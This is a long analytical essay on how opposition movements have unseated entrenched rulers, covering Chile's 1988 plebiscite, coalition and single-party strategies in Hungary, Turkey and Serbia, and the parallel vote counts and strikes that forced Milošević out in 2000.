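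Chile's opposition parties had to decide whether to take part in the 1988 plebiscite, though they did not need a joint candidate. Voting seemed to mean accepting Pinochet's constitution as legitimate, and he had already won plebiscites in 1978 and 1980. Few Chileans believed that the government would keep its promise to legalize parties, or that legalization would do much good, according to ADST's *Chile's 1988 Plebiscite and the End of Pinochet's Dictatorship* (2014), from an American diplomatic history organization.

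The mass protests of 1983 and 1984 had not removed Pinochet, and an attempt to assassinate him in 1986 led to more repression. Patricio Aylwin, a leading Christian Democrat, had argued since 1984 that the opposition should stop disputing the constitution's legitimacy and use its rules. In February 1988 thirteen parties formed an alliance to campaign for a No vote. It included the Christian Democrats, who had opposed Allende, and socialists who had governed with him. The Communist Party did not join and endorsed a No vote only in mid-1988.

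### Getting people to register

The military had destroyed the electoral rolls after the coup, and new ones opened only in February 1987. Registration was voluntary, but voting was compulsory for anyone who registered. Opponents who thought the vote was pointless could stay off the rolls, so the parties had to persuade them long before polling day.

Parties also had to register to have official watchers at the polling stations, which meant giving the government the names of thousands of members. The constitution banned Marxist parties, so the socialist Ricardo Lagos and others founded the Party for Democracy (PPD), which people on the left could join for the plebiscite. Supporters of the junta set up a decoy, the Chilean Socialist Party, to draw people away from the No side, according to the encyclopedia article *1988 Chilean presidential referendum*.

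About 7.5 million people registered, an estimated 90 percent of voting-age adults, according to *The Legacy of the Pinochet Regime in Chile* (González and Prem, 2023). Fear does not seem to have kept people in the worst-treated areas from taking part. *The Geography of Repression and Opposition to Autocracy* (Bautista and colleagues, 2021) compared counties by their distance from military bases that predated the coup. The locations of these bases were unrelated to earlier election results. Counties near them suffered more killings and disappearances under Pinochet, yet in 1988 their residents were more likely to register and to vote No.

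The regime had killed most of its victims in the 1970s, and state violence had fallen sharply by the time of the plebiscite. The Chilean evidence therefore mostly concerns people who remember repression, and who may be angry enough to vote against the government. People who expect repression soon may stay at home instead.

### Fifteen minutes a night

In the month before the vote, each side received 15 minutes of free television time a day, usually late in the evening. Pinochet's government controlled the stations and most of the remaining airtime. Even so, the two sides' programmes drew one of the largest audiences in Chilean television.

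The Yes campaign pointed to recent economic growth and warned that the opposition would bring back communism and ruin the economy. It tried to make people doubt that such a mixed alliance could govern. The No campaign used a news programme with a popular presenter to discuss human rights abuses and other subjects that television usually ignored. It also used a cheerful song to promise that joy was on its way. According to Swissinfo, the aim was to calm people's fears and bring them together, and the campaign even portrayed policemen as fellow Chileans.

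Two studies find that the No programme won votes. Boas (2015), in *Voting for Democracy*, matched similar respondents in a survey taken after the plebiscite to estimate the effect of each side's advertising. The No advertising made people more likely to vote against Pinochet, while the Yes advertising had no discernible effect. But people who had voted for the winning side may have been more likely to remember watching its programmes.

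González and Prem (2018), in *Can television bring down a dictator*, avoid this problem by combining surveys from before the vote with official election data. They also find that exposure to television increased the opposition's vote, by a large amount compared with similar estimates from democracies. In an earlier version of the study, they report that companies linked to Pinochet lost stock market value after the broadcasts began, so investors seem to have thought the campaign was hurting him. However, television owners may have differed from other Chileans in ways that are hard to measure.

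Pinochet lost by 12 points, so the broadcasts decided the result only if they moved at least six in every hundred voters from Yes to No, or had an equivalent effect on turnout. Whether they did is uncertain. Some polls showed the No ahead before the first programme, although González and Prem write that the surveys gave no clear prediction.

### The night of the count

Most people expected Pinochet to ignore a defeat, so the opposition organized a parallel vote tabulation, an independent estimate or count of the result based on figures from polling stations. Opposition watchers covered the country's more than 22,000 polling tables and reported the totals to Santiago. A separate committee for free elections made a quick estimate from a sample.

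At about half past seven the government announced results from just 79 tables, with the Yes well ahead. The Yes was still ahead in its second announcement, at ten. The government then stopped publishing results, while the opposition's figures showed a clear victory for the No. Around midnight Sergio Onofre Jarpa, a right-wing politician and former interior minister under Pinochet, acknowledged on television that the No was winning.

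The air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters much the same when he arrived at the presidential palace for a meeting of the junta. He later said that Pinochet had asked the other commanders for emergency powers that night and that they had refused. The government recognized the No victory at about two in the morning. The final count was 56 percent to 44.

The opposition's count made it harder to falsify the result, but the commanders also had reasons to accept it. They had promised to follow the constitution, which protected them well. Pinochet would remain president until March 1990 and could then command the army for another eight years, a guarantee that many rulers who lose elections do not have.

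### From the No to Aylwin

The alliance kept most of its members and became the Concertación de Partidos por la Democracia (Coalition of Parties for Democracy). It now needed a candidate, and its largest party, the Christian Democrats, had three contenders. Aylwin won the party's nomination early in 1989 after a contest in which members alleged tampering with the membership rolls. The other parties accepted him by the middle of the year.

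Besides the size of his party, Patricio Aylwin had the advantage of being known to the whole alliance's supporters as spokesman of the No campaign. The other parties also had a shorter wait for their next chance at the presidency, because constitutional reforms that the regime had negotiated with the opposition, and that 91 percent of voters approved in July, limited the next president to a single four-year term.

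Aylwin won 55.2 percent of the vote on 14 December 1989, against 29.4 percent for Hernán Büchi, Pinochet's former finance minister, and 15.4 percent for the businessman Francisco Javier Errázuriz. Aylwin's share was less than one point below the No vote in the 1988 plebiscite. Some people may have switched in each direction, which vote totals would not show, but the alliance cannot have lost many voters on balance.

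Gandhi and Ong's theory helps to explain why. Aylwin came from the part of the alliance whose voters were most likely to leave. Many on the left had reason to dislike him, because he had at first defended the 1973 coup, but the alternatives were further to the right, and even the Communists backed him. If the alliance had chosen a socialist such as Lagos, some Christian Democrats might have preferred Büchi.

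### What a plebiscite makes easier

A yes-or-no vote lets parties pool their support without deciding who will govern. In Chile's 1988 plebiscite, a Christian Democrat and a socialist could both vote No and each hope that their own party would lead the next government. There was no joint candidate for the regime to jail or disqualify, and poll watchers had only two totals to compare.

A plebiscite also prevents vote splitting, which could have let Pinochet win a single-round election with his 44 percent. The opposition still had to agree on a candidate afterwards, but by then it knew that most voters had rejected Pinochet, and the 1989 election allowed for a run-off if nobody won a majority.

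Pinochet won earlier plebiscites, so a yes-or-no question alone was not enough to defeat him. The 1980 plebiscite had no electoral register, and the opposition could neither campaign freely nor check the count. Even with an active opposition campaign, a No vote may be hard to win. *Persistent Polarizing Effects of Persuasion* describes a field experiment in Turkey before a referendum on weakening the limits on executive power. Volunteers from the largest party on the No side delivered campaign information to voters. The information pushed voters further apart instead of moving them all towards No, and the effect was still visible in elections one and two years later.

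People who vote No in a referendum do not always vote for the opposition in the next election. In February 2000, 55 percent of Zimbabwe's voters rejected a draft constitution that Robert Mugabe supported. In June, after a violent campaign, his party narrowly won the parliamentary election.

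## Broad coalitions that lost and single lists that won

Hungary's opposition parties united in 2022 and lost by almost 20 points. Four years later a new party, Tisza, defeated the same prime minister without an alliance. In Turkey, an opposition alliance lost the presidential election of May 2023, but its largest member won the local elections on its own ten months later. These reversals are the main evidence against the view that only a broad coalition can beat an authoritarian ruler. Serbia is harder to classify because the students' list that won in October 2026 did so after many opposition parties had stood aside for it.

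### Hungary's six parties in 2022

Six parties ran together in Hungary's election of 3 April 2022, ranging from the left-liberal Democratic Coalition (DK) to Jobbik, which had been a far-right party a few years earlier. They had little choice under the electoral law. In autumn 2021 they held a primary to pick their district candidates and, over two rounds, a candidate for prime minister. More than 600,000 people voted in each round.

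DK's Klára Dobrev led the first round with about 35 percent. Gergely Karácsony, the mayor of Budapest, had 27 percent, and Péter Márki-Zay, a conservative small-town mayor, had 20. The two mayors agreed that one should withdraw so that the other could beat Dobrev, but each thought the other should do it. In *Why Oppositions Lose Together and Win Alone*, Edgar Şar and Pelin Ayan Musil argue that this deadlock made the whole opposition look paralysed. Karácsony gave way a few days before the run-off, which Márki-Zay won with 57 percent. Márki-Zay led no major party, so he had to campaign through six organizations, and he had just beaten several of their leaders.

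Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks before the election. Márki-Zay suggested that Hungary could send military support, and Orbán, who was promising to keep the country out of the war, used the remark against him. Voters heard much more from Orbán than from Márki-Zay, who was given five minutes on public television to present his programme. The government had also just refunded a year's income tax to most parents and paid pensioners an extra month's pension.

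Fidesz won 54 percent of the list vote and 135 of the 199 seats. The alliance won 34 percent and 57 seats. In 2018 the same parties had won more than 46 percent between them on separate lists, so their share fell by about a quarter after they united.

Şar and Musil attribute part of this loss to Jobbik's rural and right-wing supporters moving to Our Homeland, a far-right party founded by former Jobbik politicians. But Our Homeland won only 5.9 percent, and even with all of those votes the alliance would have lost by about 14 points. Fidesz's share rose by five points, which suggests that some Jobbik voters preferred Orbán to their party's new partners. Gandhi and Ong's model of conditional voters predicts such defections when a party's supporters are closer to the ruler than to the party's allies.

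### Turkey's dispute over a candidate

Turkey's Nation Alliance also had six members. The largest were the secularist CHP and the nationalist İYİ Party. Former ministers from Erdoğan's AKP led two of the other four. The alliance published a joint programme with more than 2,000 policy goals but did not name a presidential candidate until March 2023, ten weeks before the election.

Most of the partners backed the CHP's leader, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. İYİ's leader, Meral Akşener, thought Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, or Ankara's mayor, Mansur Yavaş, had a better chance. She walked out on 3 March and returned three days later, after the others agreed that both mayors would become vice-presidents.

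Arab Center Washington DC's *How to Topple an Autocrat* explains why party leaders might have preferred the weaker candidate. The Turkish presidency is very powerful, and a popular president would have owed the smaller parties nothing. A candidate who could win over conservative voters directly would also not have needed the former AKP ministers. This is Gandhi's commitment problem again, but here the partners dealt with it by choosing someone they did not fear. Unlike Yavaş, İmamoğlu also faced a possible political ban. In December 2022 a court had sentenced him to prison and a ban for insulting election officials, and his appeal was still pending.

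The alliance needed both Kurdish voters and Turkish nationalists, and Erdoğan used the Kurdish question to divide them. The main pro-Kurdish party supported Kılıçdaroğlu instead of running its own presidential candidate. Erdoğan accused him of working with the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group, and played a doctored video at a rally that spliced a PKK commander into a CHP campaign film. Some nationalist voters turned to Sinan Oğan, who won 5.2 percent in the first round.

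The joint parliamentary lists also caused problems. Candidates from the four small parties took nearly 40 of the CHP's 169 seats, but Şar and Musil report that many secular voters disliked voting for religious conservatives and that many conservatives would not vote for a CHP list.

Erdoğan led the first round by 49.5 percent to 44.9. If turnout stayed the same, Kılıçdaroğlu needed more than 90 percent of the votes that had gone to other candidates to win the run-off. Oğan endorsed Erdoğan, who won by 52.2 percent to 47.8. In 2018, the opposition's several candidates had won a combined 47.4 percent. The united opposition gained less than half a point on that, even though Turkey had since suffered inflation of up to 85 percent and an earthquake that killed more than 50,000 people.

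Here too the campaign was very unequal. According to an opposition member of the broadcasting regulator, state television gave Erdoğan more than 32 hours of coverage in April and Kılıçdaroğlu 32 minutes. The government had raised the minimum wage by 55 percent in January and let about two million people retire early.

### The CHP without its allies

The alliance broke up after the defeat. In November 2023 the CHP replaced Kılıçdaroğlu with Özgür Özel, who proposed cooperating with İYİ in the local elections, but İYİ refused. The CHP and the pro-Kurdish party cooperated in a few cities, but the opposition parties ran against each other nearly everywhere.

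On 31 March 2024 the CHP won 37.8 percent of the vote, ahead of the AKP's 35.5, and took the main mayoralty in 35 of the 81 provinces. In Istanbul, İYİ and the pro-Kurdish party had each won about 8 percent in the 2023 parliamentary election, but their candidates for mayor together got less than 3 percent. The CHP's İmamoğlu won by more than 11 points. Most supporters of the two smaller parties had evidently decided on their own to back the strongest opposition candidate.

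However, the CHP got about 17.4 million votes, fewer than the 19 million the alliance had won in the 2023 parliamentary election. The AKP's vote fell by about three million. Turnout dropped from 87 to 78 percent, and New Welfare, an Islamist party that had supported Erdoğan in 2023, ran separately and won 6 percent. AKP supporters could also stay at home or cast a protest vote more safely, because a local election would not remove the national government. The result is good evidence that opposition voters can coordinate without a pact, but weaker evidence that the CHP alone would have beaten Erdoğan in 2023.

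### Tisza's victory in 2026

Péter Magyar's rise began in February 2024, when Hungarians learned that President Katalin Novák had pardoned a children's home official convicted of helping to cover up sexual abuse by his superior. Novák resigned, and Magyar, a Fidesz insider and the former husband of a justice minister, publicly broke with the party. He took over Tisza, a little-known party that won 30 percent of the vote in that June's European Parliament election, while an alliance led by DK won 8 percent.

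Magyar refused to work with the older opposition and called DK the "blue Fidesz". Local groups known as Tisza Islands recruited supporters in places where the older parties had barely campaigned. Magyar took conservative positions on migration and avoided arguments about LGBTQ rights, which made it harder for Orbán to portray him as left-wing. On 12 April 2026 Tisza won enough seats to amend the constitution, and Fidesz and its junior partner fell from 135 seats to 52.

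Tisza had no coalition partners, but some rival parties chose not to run against it. Momentum, a liberal party from the 2022 alliance, made that decision in mid-2025, and other small parties later did the same. DK and Our Homeland still ran. The parties that withdrew received no seats or ministries in return. Their decisions helped in the single-member districts, where even a few votes for another opposition candidate could have let Fidesz win, but most of their former voters had already moved to Tisza by then.

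### One credible party against a broad coalition

Şar and Musil argue that the single parties did better for three reasons. First, these parties could choose a candidate and a message without bargaining. Second, they deprived the ruler of familiar targets. Orbán had spent years campaigning against Ferenc Gyurcsány, the unpopular former prime minister who founded DK, but Magyar attacked DK himself. Third, they could appeal to all opposition voters directly, instead of relying on party leaders whose supporters might not follow them. Şar and Musil think that the failed alliances made the single parties' success possible by discrediting alliances and freeing opposition voters to gather around a stronger party.

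Feldman and McCoy draw the opposite lesson from the 80 elections they studied, in which full coalitions won about twice as often as oppositions that did not unite. In Honduras in 2021, Salvador Nasralla gave up his candidacy, became Xiomara Castro's running mate and helped her win. In Brazil the next year, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva beat Jair Bolsonaro after choosing Geraldo Alckmin, a centre-right politician he had defeated in 2006, as his running mate. Feldman and McCoy advise parties to unite as soon as democratic decline becomes obvious, because their chance of winning shrinks as the decline continues.

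Neither set of evidence settles the argument. Feldman and McCoy's group of oppositions without a coalition includes badly fragmented ones as well as any with a single dominant party, so its low success rate is weak evidence about parties like Tisza. Şar and Musil compare two alliances that lost with two parties that won, but do not examine dominant challengers who lost, such as Kizza Besigye in Uganda in 2016. They also acknowledge that coalitions defeated entrenched rulers in Slovakia, Croatia, Kenya and Malaysia.

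The opposition defeats in Hungary in 2022 and Turkey in 2023 don't show that a different strategy would have worked, because democracy in both countries had already declined severely. Feldman and McCoy call a decline severe when a country has lost at least 0.30 points on a liberal democracy index that runs from 0 to 1, and every opposition in their data lost after that point. Tisza's later victory in Hungary shows that an opposition can still win after a severe decline.

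Arab Center Washington DC takes a position between the two, arguing that Turkey's opposition was right to build a broad coalition but chose the wrong candidate. This is plausible because another candidate would have won by persuading about 2.2% of voters to switch, and many polls had shown İmamoğlu and Yavaş running ahead of Kılıçdaroğlu. Şar and Musil could answer that bargaining among six party leaders produced Kılıçdaroğlu's candidacy. That answer works less well for Hungary, where voters chose Márki-Zay in a primary. It is also hard to imagine any candidate making up the 20-point gap there.

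### Serbia's opposition before the students

Serbia's opposition also first ran as a coalition and lost. After two mass shootings in May 2023 set off large protests, most of the pro-European parties formed an alliance called Serbia Against Violence. In the parliamentary election on 17 December, it won 23.7 percent of the vote, while President Aleksandar Vučić's Serbian Progressive Party won 46.7 percent and a majority of seats. International observers reported biased media, pressure on public employees and misuse of state resources.

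Serbia distributes seats in proportion to the national vote, so the opposition lost few seats by running separately. The three largest opposition lists outside the alliance together won about 12 percent of the vote. Even if every opposition party had joined the alliance and kept its voters, the alliance would have had well under 40 percent. To win, it needed votes from people who had not voted for any opposition party.

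The protest movement that found those people began in November 2024, when a canopy at the railway station in Novi Sad collapsed and killed 16 people. Students blocked their faculties and led demonstrations against corruption for nearly two years. They eventually demanded an early election and prepared a list of candidates, but would not form an alliance with the opposition parties. A student told the weekly Vreme that their only condition was that the list contain no active politicians. Radomir Lazović, co-president of the Green-Left Front, at first preferred a joint agreement among all the government's opponents.

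### How Serbia's parties stood aside

The parties announced their withdrawals one at a time. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research centre, reported in March that the centre-left Democratic Party and the nationalist movement Dveri intended to stand aside and endorse the students. Lazović's party followed on 31 July. According to Beta Briefing's *Green-Left Front to Support General Election Ticket Nominated by Student Movement* (2026), the party expected the students to support European integration and seek legal accountability for the old government's abuses, but did not make its support conditional on either. It also said it was keeping its own programme and identity.

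Vučić called the election on 9 September. The same day, groups of academics published an open letter asking the remaining parties to consider only whether running would make a return to democracy more or less likely. On 15 September the three-party coalition People's Serbia withdrew the list it had just submitted. One of its leaders, Miroslav Aleksić, said Vučić could be fought only in a "referendum atmosphere", according to Federalna's *Oporbene stranke u Srbiji odustaju od svojih izbornih lista* (2026). The coalition offered the students its election monitors and other resources. DTT-NET's *Dozens of Serbia opposition parties and movements decide not to run* (2026) counted 15 parties and movements that had stood aside by that evening.

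Others refused to withdraw. Zdravko Ponoš, whose party SRCE belonged to the European Serbia coalition, answered a report that it might withdraw with "Neće" ("It won't"), according to *Ko se iz opozicije povlači, a ko ostaje na izborima?* (2026). Three days later, IN Medija's *Serija povlačenja sa liste „Evropska Srbija* (2026) reported that several senior politicians from one of his partners, including its deputy leader, were taking their names off the list. Eighteen lists still appeared on the ballot.

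The bargaining formula used earlier cannot explain these withdrawals, because the students offered no posts in return. It leaves out the value a party places on removing the ruler, whoever replaces him. If T is that value, and d is the amount by which the party's withdrawal raises the chance of removing him, the party stands aside when

d × T > a × W + s

The right-hand side is still the value of running alone. By September none of the parties had much chance of leading a government, so a was close to zero. The value of running separately, s, had fallen too, because a small list might miss the 3 percent threshold and win nothing. For a party whose supporters would blame it for helping Vučić, s could even be negative. The Democratic Party's leader was already saying that anyone who did not back the students was helping Vučić, knowingly or not. The students had promised the parties nothing,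 so the parties did not have to trust them to keep their word.

### The result and the handover

In Serbia's parliamentary election on 25 October 2026, the Student List won 53.7 percent of the vote in the final official count and Vučić's list won 39.5 percent. All the other lists together won less than 7 percent. The Citizen's *Serbia's students enter parliament after historic election* (2026) reports that the Student List won 140 of the 250 seats and Vučić's list won 103.

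The students would probably have won even if the other parties had not withdrawn. They would still have had a majority after losing as many as 11 points to lists below the threshold, assuming other small lists kept their seven seats. If they had lost more than about five points to a list that passed the threshold, they would not have had a majority of their own, but the two lists could have governed together. In a June poll reported by bne IntelliNews, 45 percent of decided voters supported a possible student list. Most of the parties withdrew after that, so their voters seem to have switched to the students before the withdrawals.

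The withdrawals may also have helped in ways this arithmetic doesn't measure. They gave the students experienced poll watchers and made the election look more like Chile's yes-or-no vote, in which voters could not cite a divided opposition as a reason to stay home.

Vučić accepted defeat, but in early December the transfer of power was incomplete. He had resigned as president in September, before the end of his term. On 19 November the new parliament elected Aleksandar Čupić of the Student List as its speaker, which also made him acting president until the presidential election on 27 December. Prime Minister Đuro Macut's previous government was still in office. Deputy speaker Adem Mavrić hoped for a new one by the end of the year, according to European Western Balkans' *Serbia’s new government could be formed by the end of the year* (2026). The movement had narrowed its choice of prime minister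 to four of its members of parliament, as Oslobođenje's *Četvero poslanika Studentske liste u trci za mandatara Vlade Srbije* (2026) reported on 4 December. The constitution allows 90 days from parliament's first sitting to form a government, so the delay was lawful.

### Unity without a joint programme

Serbia offers some evidence for both sides of the argument. Parties from the green left to the nationalist right stood aside for the same challenger, as advocates of broad coalitions would recommend. But they did not negotiate a programme or share out posts, and voters saw only one list, as Şar and Musil would recommend. Serbia does not completely fit their theory, though, because they stress that the CHP and Tisza looked ready to govern, while the Student List had never governed anything and won before choosing a prime minister. Perhaps voters who are angry enough at a government will accept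 an untested replacement, especially one with no connection to the parties that have failed to remove that government.

The Hungarian, Turkish and Serbian victories are therefore evidence against formal alliances more than against unity. In all three, most opposition voters backed one challenger, and in Hungary and Serbia other parties helped by withdrawing. The alliances that lost in 2022 and 2023 also won most of the opposition vote. They lost because that vote was too small, and the bargains that held them together may have made it harder to win over other voters.

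Voters can unite this way only when they know who the strongest challenger is. Hungarian voters learned this from Tisza's result in the 2024 European election, and Serbian voters learned it from polls. South Koreans could not tell in 1987, when the two Kims were almost level, and Nigeria's opposition voters face a similar problem with Atiku Abubakar and Peter Obi. In such cases, opposition leaders still have to reach an agreement, or wait for a run-off if the rules provide for one.

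A party that stands aside without an agreement also has little influence over what follows. The Green-Left Front endorsed the students more than six weeks before they began presenting their 11-point plan. After the election, Mavrić said that Serbia would continue towards EU membership, as the Front had hoped, but also spoke against sanctions on Russia. The students have a majority and can govern without the parties that withdrew.

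### The economy, scandals and the European Union

Economic conditions may explain much of the difference between Hungary's two elections. The economy grew by about 7 percent in 2021, and the government spent heavily before the 2022 vote. Inflation then rose above 25 percent, the highest in the EU, and the economy barely grew from 2023 to 2025. The EU also withheld billions of euros from Hungary over corruption and the rule of law. A coalition might have done much better in 2026 than in 2022, although it would still have had to explain why it included DK.

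Erdoğan won Turkey's 2023 election despite very high inflation, so a bad economy is not enough to defeat a ruler. But after that election, his government raised interest rates from 8.5 to 50 percent, and pensioners complained that their incomes were not keeping up with prices. By the local elections ten months later, voters had more reason to punish the AKP, regardless of what the opposition did.

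Scandals are even harder to separate from the challengers, because the pardon affair launched Magyar's career in opposition and the canopy collapse created the student movement. Both events were easy to understand and could anger people who cared little about courts or electoral law. Hern and Jacob similarly find that voters punish visible abuses more than subtle ones, though they measured repression, not corruption. Turkey's earthquake also exposed officials' failure to enforce building rules, but it produced no new challenger before the election three months later.

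Şar and Musil emphasize EU membership in explaining why Magyar could run and İmamoğlu, in prison since March 2025, may not be able to. Jailing an opposition leader could have exposed Hungary to court cases and further funding losses, whereas Turkey is outside the EU and its European allies need its army. Hungary's EU membership also protected Magyar more directly, because he had immunity as a member of the European Parliament. In October 2025, the Parliament refused Hungarian prosecutors' request to lift it.

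Serbia is only a candidate for membership, so Vučić's defeat shows that an opposition can win without this protection. The EU still had some influence there. According to Mavrić, it had frozen development money over the previous government's record on human rights and the rule of law. The students were also protected because they made decisions in open assemblies and had no single leader, so arresting one person would not have left the list without a candidate for prime minister.

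## Protecting the count and forcing the ruler out

Vučić conceded defeat in 2026, but an earlier Serbian ruler, Slobodan Milošević, did not do so readily in 2000. His election commission announced misleading figures, and he gave up only after a crowd stormed the federal parliament and the police stopped defending it. An opposition that wins the vote may therefore have to prove that it won and then force the ruler out. Oppositions in several postcommunist countries did this between 1996 and 2005, using what scholars call the electoral revolution model.

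### The model in order

The opposition parties first unite behind one candidate or list. Together with civic groups, they then register new voters and persuade them to turn out, because officials find it harder to falsify a large defeat than a narrow one. Before election day they train volunteers to watch the polling stations. When voting ends, the volunteers copy each station's result and send it to a central office, which publishes a national figure as soon as it can.

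If the official result differs from the opposition's own count, the opposition calls protests and strikes. By then its leaders should have been talking to police and army officers for weeks, so the officers know what to expect from a new government and have a reason not to defend the old one. Each step makes the next more likely to work. For example, more people will risk joining a protest if they have seen figures showing that their candidate won.

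*The Real Causes of the Color Revolutions* (Way, 2008) adds youth movements, humour and foreign assistance to the usual elements of a color revolution. Activists who had succeeded in one country often trained those in the next, from Slovakia to Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine. Chile's opposition had already used most of these methods in 1988, and Way finds some of them in Albania in 1992 and Belarus in 1994. The word "revolution" overstates the change in some of these cases, and Wahman criticizes it because a new government often keeps the undemocratic institutions it inherits.

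### Counting every station or a sample

A parallel vote tabulation can cover every polling station or a random sample of them. A full tally has no sampling error, and the opposition can compare it with the official results station by station to find where officials changed the numbers. But it takes thousands of volunteers. A sample of a few hundred stations is cheaper and faster, though it can only show that the national total is wrong, not where the fraud happened.

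Suppose observers report from n randomly chosen stations of similar size. A candidate's average share at those stations is an estimate of the national share, with a 95 percent margin of error of about

1.96 × S / √n

where S is the standard deviation of the candidate's share, which measures how much it varies from station to station. With S = 0.15 and 600 stations, the margin is 1.96 × 0.15 / 24.5 = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

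If each station has 500 voters, those 600 stations hold 300,000 ballots. A random sample of 300,000 individual ballots would have a margin of error of less than 0.2 points. The station sample is less precise because neighbours tend to vote alike, so it is about as accurate as a perfectly random poll of 6,700 people. Unlike a poll, the station count does not depend on people's willingness to say how they voted.

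In a two-candidate race, the margin of error on the lead is twice as large, or 2.4 points, because every vote that moves from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two votes. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many stations. A sample of 600 stations would expose fraud on the scale that Levitsky and Way estimate for Ukraine in 2004, about 10 percent of the vote, but it could not settle a race decided by half a point.

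### When a parallel count fails

The formula covers only random error. Suppose the opposition wins 60 percent in the cities and 40 percent in the countryside, each with half the voters, so the true result is a tie. If its watchers report from 90 percent of city stations but only 50 percent of rural ones, its figures will show it winning almost 53 percent. Collecting more reports in the same way would not correct this error, but choosing a random sample of stations before election day would, as long as observers reach all of them.

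Officials can also expel observers, and are most likely to do so where they plan to cheat. The government can then claim that the observers' count differs from the official one only because it is missing those polling stations.

A parallel count is even less useful against fraud committed before counting starts. If officials put false names on the voter roll and stuff the box with ballots for them, observers will accurately copy down a false result. Yugoslavia's rules in 2000 made this easy. The OSCE, a European security organization that also monitors elections, reported in *Elections in the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (2000) that parties could not inspect the voter registers and voters did not have to sign for their ballots. Observers can record such problems separately, but they cannot use those records to correct the vote total.

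### Serbia's quarrelling opposition

By 2000 Milošević had led Serbia for more than ten years and was president of Yugoslavia, which had shrunk to Serbia and Montenegro. The opposition had come close to uniting before. In the winter of 1996–97, hundreds of thousands of people protested in Belgrade for 88 days after the government refused to recognize opposition victories in local elections. The government eventually recognized them, but Milošević stayed in power. *Whither the Bulldozer?* (Cevallos, 2001) describes how news of secret meetings between Milošević and some of the most prominent opposition leaders then damaged the opposition's alliance, Zajedno ("Together").

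Two of those leaders lost more public trust around the time of the Kosovo war in 1999. Vuk Drašković of the Serbian Renewal Movement joined Milošević's government as a deputy prime minister. Zoran Đinđić of the Democratic Party disappointed many Serbs by spending NATO's bombing campaign in Montenegro after receiving credible death threats. Another opposition alliance broke down late that year.

In July 2000 Milošević had the constitution changed so that voters would elect the Yugoslav president directly, and called an election for 24 September, well before his term ended. Eighteen parties formed the Democratic Opposition of Serbia. Opinion surveys had shown that a united opposition could beat Milošević, but that voters distrusted both Drašković and Đinđić. After further surveys, the alliance chose Vojislav Koštunica, who led a small party and was little known outside politics.

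Koštunica was a moderate nationalist who criticized American policy and refused American money, so the government had trouble portraying him as a foreign agent. Đinđić could also accept his candidacy because the Yugoslav presidency had few formal powers, and Đinđić could still hope to become prime minister of Serbia. Drašković's party stayed out of the alliance and ran its own candidate, who won about 3 percent. Montenegro's government boycotted the election.

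### Otpor and foreign money

Students at Belgrade University founded Otpor ("Resistance") in 1998. It eventually claimed more than 70,000 activists, who put up posters of a clenched fist and the slogan "Gotov je!" ("He's finished!") all over Serbia. Local branches acted on their own, and Otpor kept its leadership secret so that the police could not stop it with a few arrests. At rallies it pushed the opposition party leaders onto the stage together.

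Otpor was also good at embarrassing the police. After officers raided its Belgrade office and took its posters, a spokesperson announced that a new shipment would arrive the next afternoon. The police came back and confiscated the boxes, which were empty. But the police also detained about 2,500 political activists between May and 20 September, according to a Belgrade human rights group's estimate cited by the OSCE.

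Otpor and other groups campaigned to get young people to vote, and turnout in Serbia was above 70 percent. Nobody can tell how much the campaign contributed to that. Way thinks the country's economic crisis, which threatened to leave it without electricity in winter, probably did more than Otpor to turn people against Milošević.

Cevallos reports that most sources put American spending at around $25 million, while others give $41 million for 1999 and 2000 alone. Jennings, in *Serbia's October Revolution*, estimates that democracy aid from all foreign sources came to nearly $150 million between 1988 and 2000, almost two-thirds of it in the last two years. The money paid for independent media, training, polls and millions of stickers. A retired American colonel, Robert Helvey, taught Otpor's activists to identify the institutions that kept Milošević in power and to win over people inside them.

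Jennings concludes that foreign influence was very important but "in no way indispensable", partly because Serbs had organized the protests of 1991–92 and 1996–97 without much outside help. But those protests did not remove Milošević, so they are weak evidence that the opposition could have succeeded without foreign money in 2000.

### Competing results

The government refused to let the OSCE observe the election. It also denied accreditation to Serbia's main independent monitoring group, the Center for Free Elections and Democracy (CeSID), and police raided its offices. On election day there were widespread reports of officials expelling opposition members from polling stations. But the opposition and CeSID had trained more than 15,000 volunteers, and they obtained certified results from the great majority of stations.

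On election night a senior government politician announced that Milošević led by 50 percent to 31. The opposition said that Koštunica had won outright, later putting his share at 52.5 percent. Two days after the vote, the chairman of the Federal Election Commission took a piece of paper from his pocket and announced that Koštunica had 48 percent and Milošević 40, which meant a run-off on 8 October. According to the OSCE's *Yugoslav election results must be published in detail* (2000), independent counts had Koštunica more than 15 points ahead.

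A candidate needed more than half of all ballots cast, including invalid ones, to win in the first round. The commission published full totals on 28 September and revised them on 10 October, after Milošević had lost power.

| | 28 September | 10 October |
|---|---|---|
| Koštunica | 2,474,392 | 2,470,304 |
| Milošević | 1,951,761 | 1,826,799 |
| All ballots cast | 5,047,289 | 4,915,090 |
| Koštunica's share of ballots cast | 49.0% | 50.3% |

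When the election commission revised the results of Yugoslavia's 2000 presidential election, Koštunica's total hardly changed, but Milošević lost about 125,000 votes and the overall count fell by 132,000 ballots. This suggests that the commission had denied Koštunica victory mainly by adding votes for Milošević. The number of registered voters also fell by about 378,000, so the commission probably left disputed polling stations out of the revised count. Some may have been in Kosovo, where officials had reported false turnout in earlier elections.

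On the revised figures, Koštunica passed the 50 percent threshold by fewer than 13,000 votes. A sample of 600 polling stations would easily have shown that he was ahead of Milošević, but with a margin of error of 1.2 points it could not have shown that he had a majority. The opposition needed a nearly complete tally to show that. If the opposition's own figure of 52.5 percent was right, a good sample would have been enough. Both totals are difficult to check because somebody burned election documents.

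The opposition refused to take part in a run-off. Koštunica would have been the clear favourite, but he would have had to accept the false count and give the government two more weeks to prepare. Winning might not have put him in office right away, because the Yugoslav prime minister had said before the vote that Milošević could stay until July 2001 whatever the result. On 4 October the Federal Constitutional Court annulled at least part of the election. CeSID later described the court and the election commissions as part of the regime's attempt to falsify the result.

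### The strikes and 5 October

The opposition called a general strike. Schools, theatres and public transport shut down, and so did the Kolubara coal mines, whose workers had long supported the ruling party. The strike at the mines drew police away from Belgrade. Drivers there faked breakdowns at busy junctions, and small protests in the suburbs kept more officers occupied.

On 5 October huge crowds arrived from the provinces. Velimir Ilić, the mayor of Čačak, brought about 1,000 armed men, many of whom had fought in Croatia, Bosnia or Kosovo. Protesters broke into the federal parliament with a bulldozer and then took over the state television building. Key police and army units refused orders to fire. Milošević conceded the next day, and Koštunica became president on 7 October.

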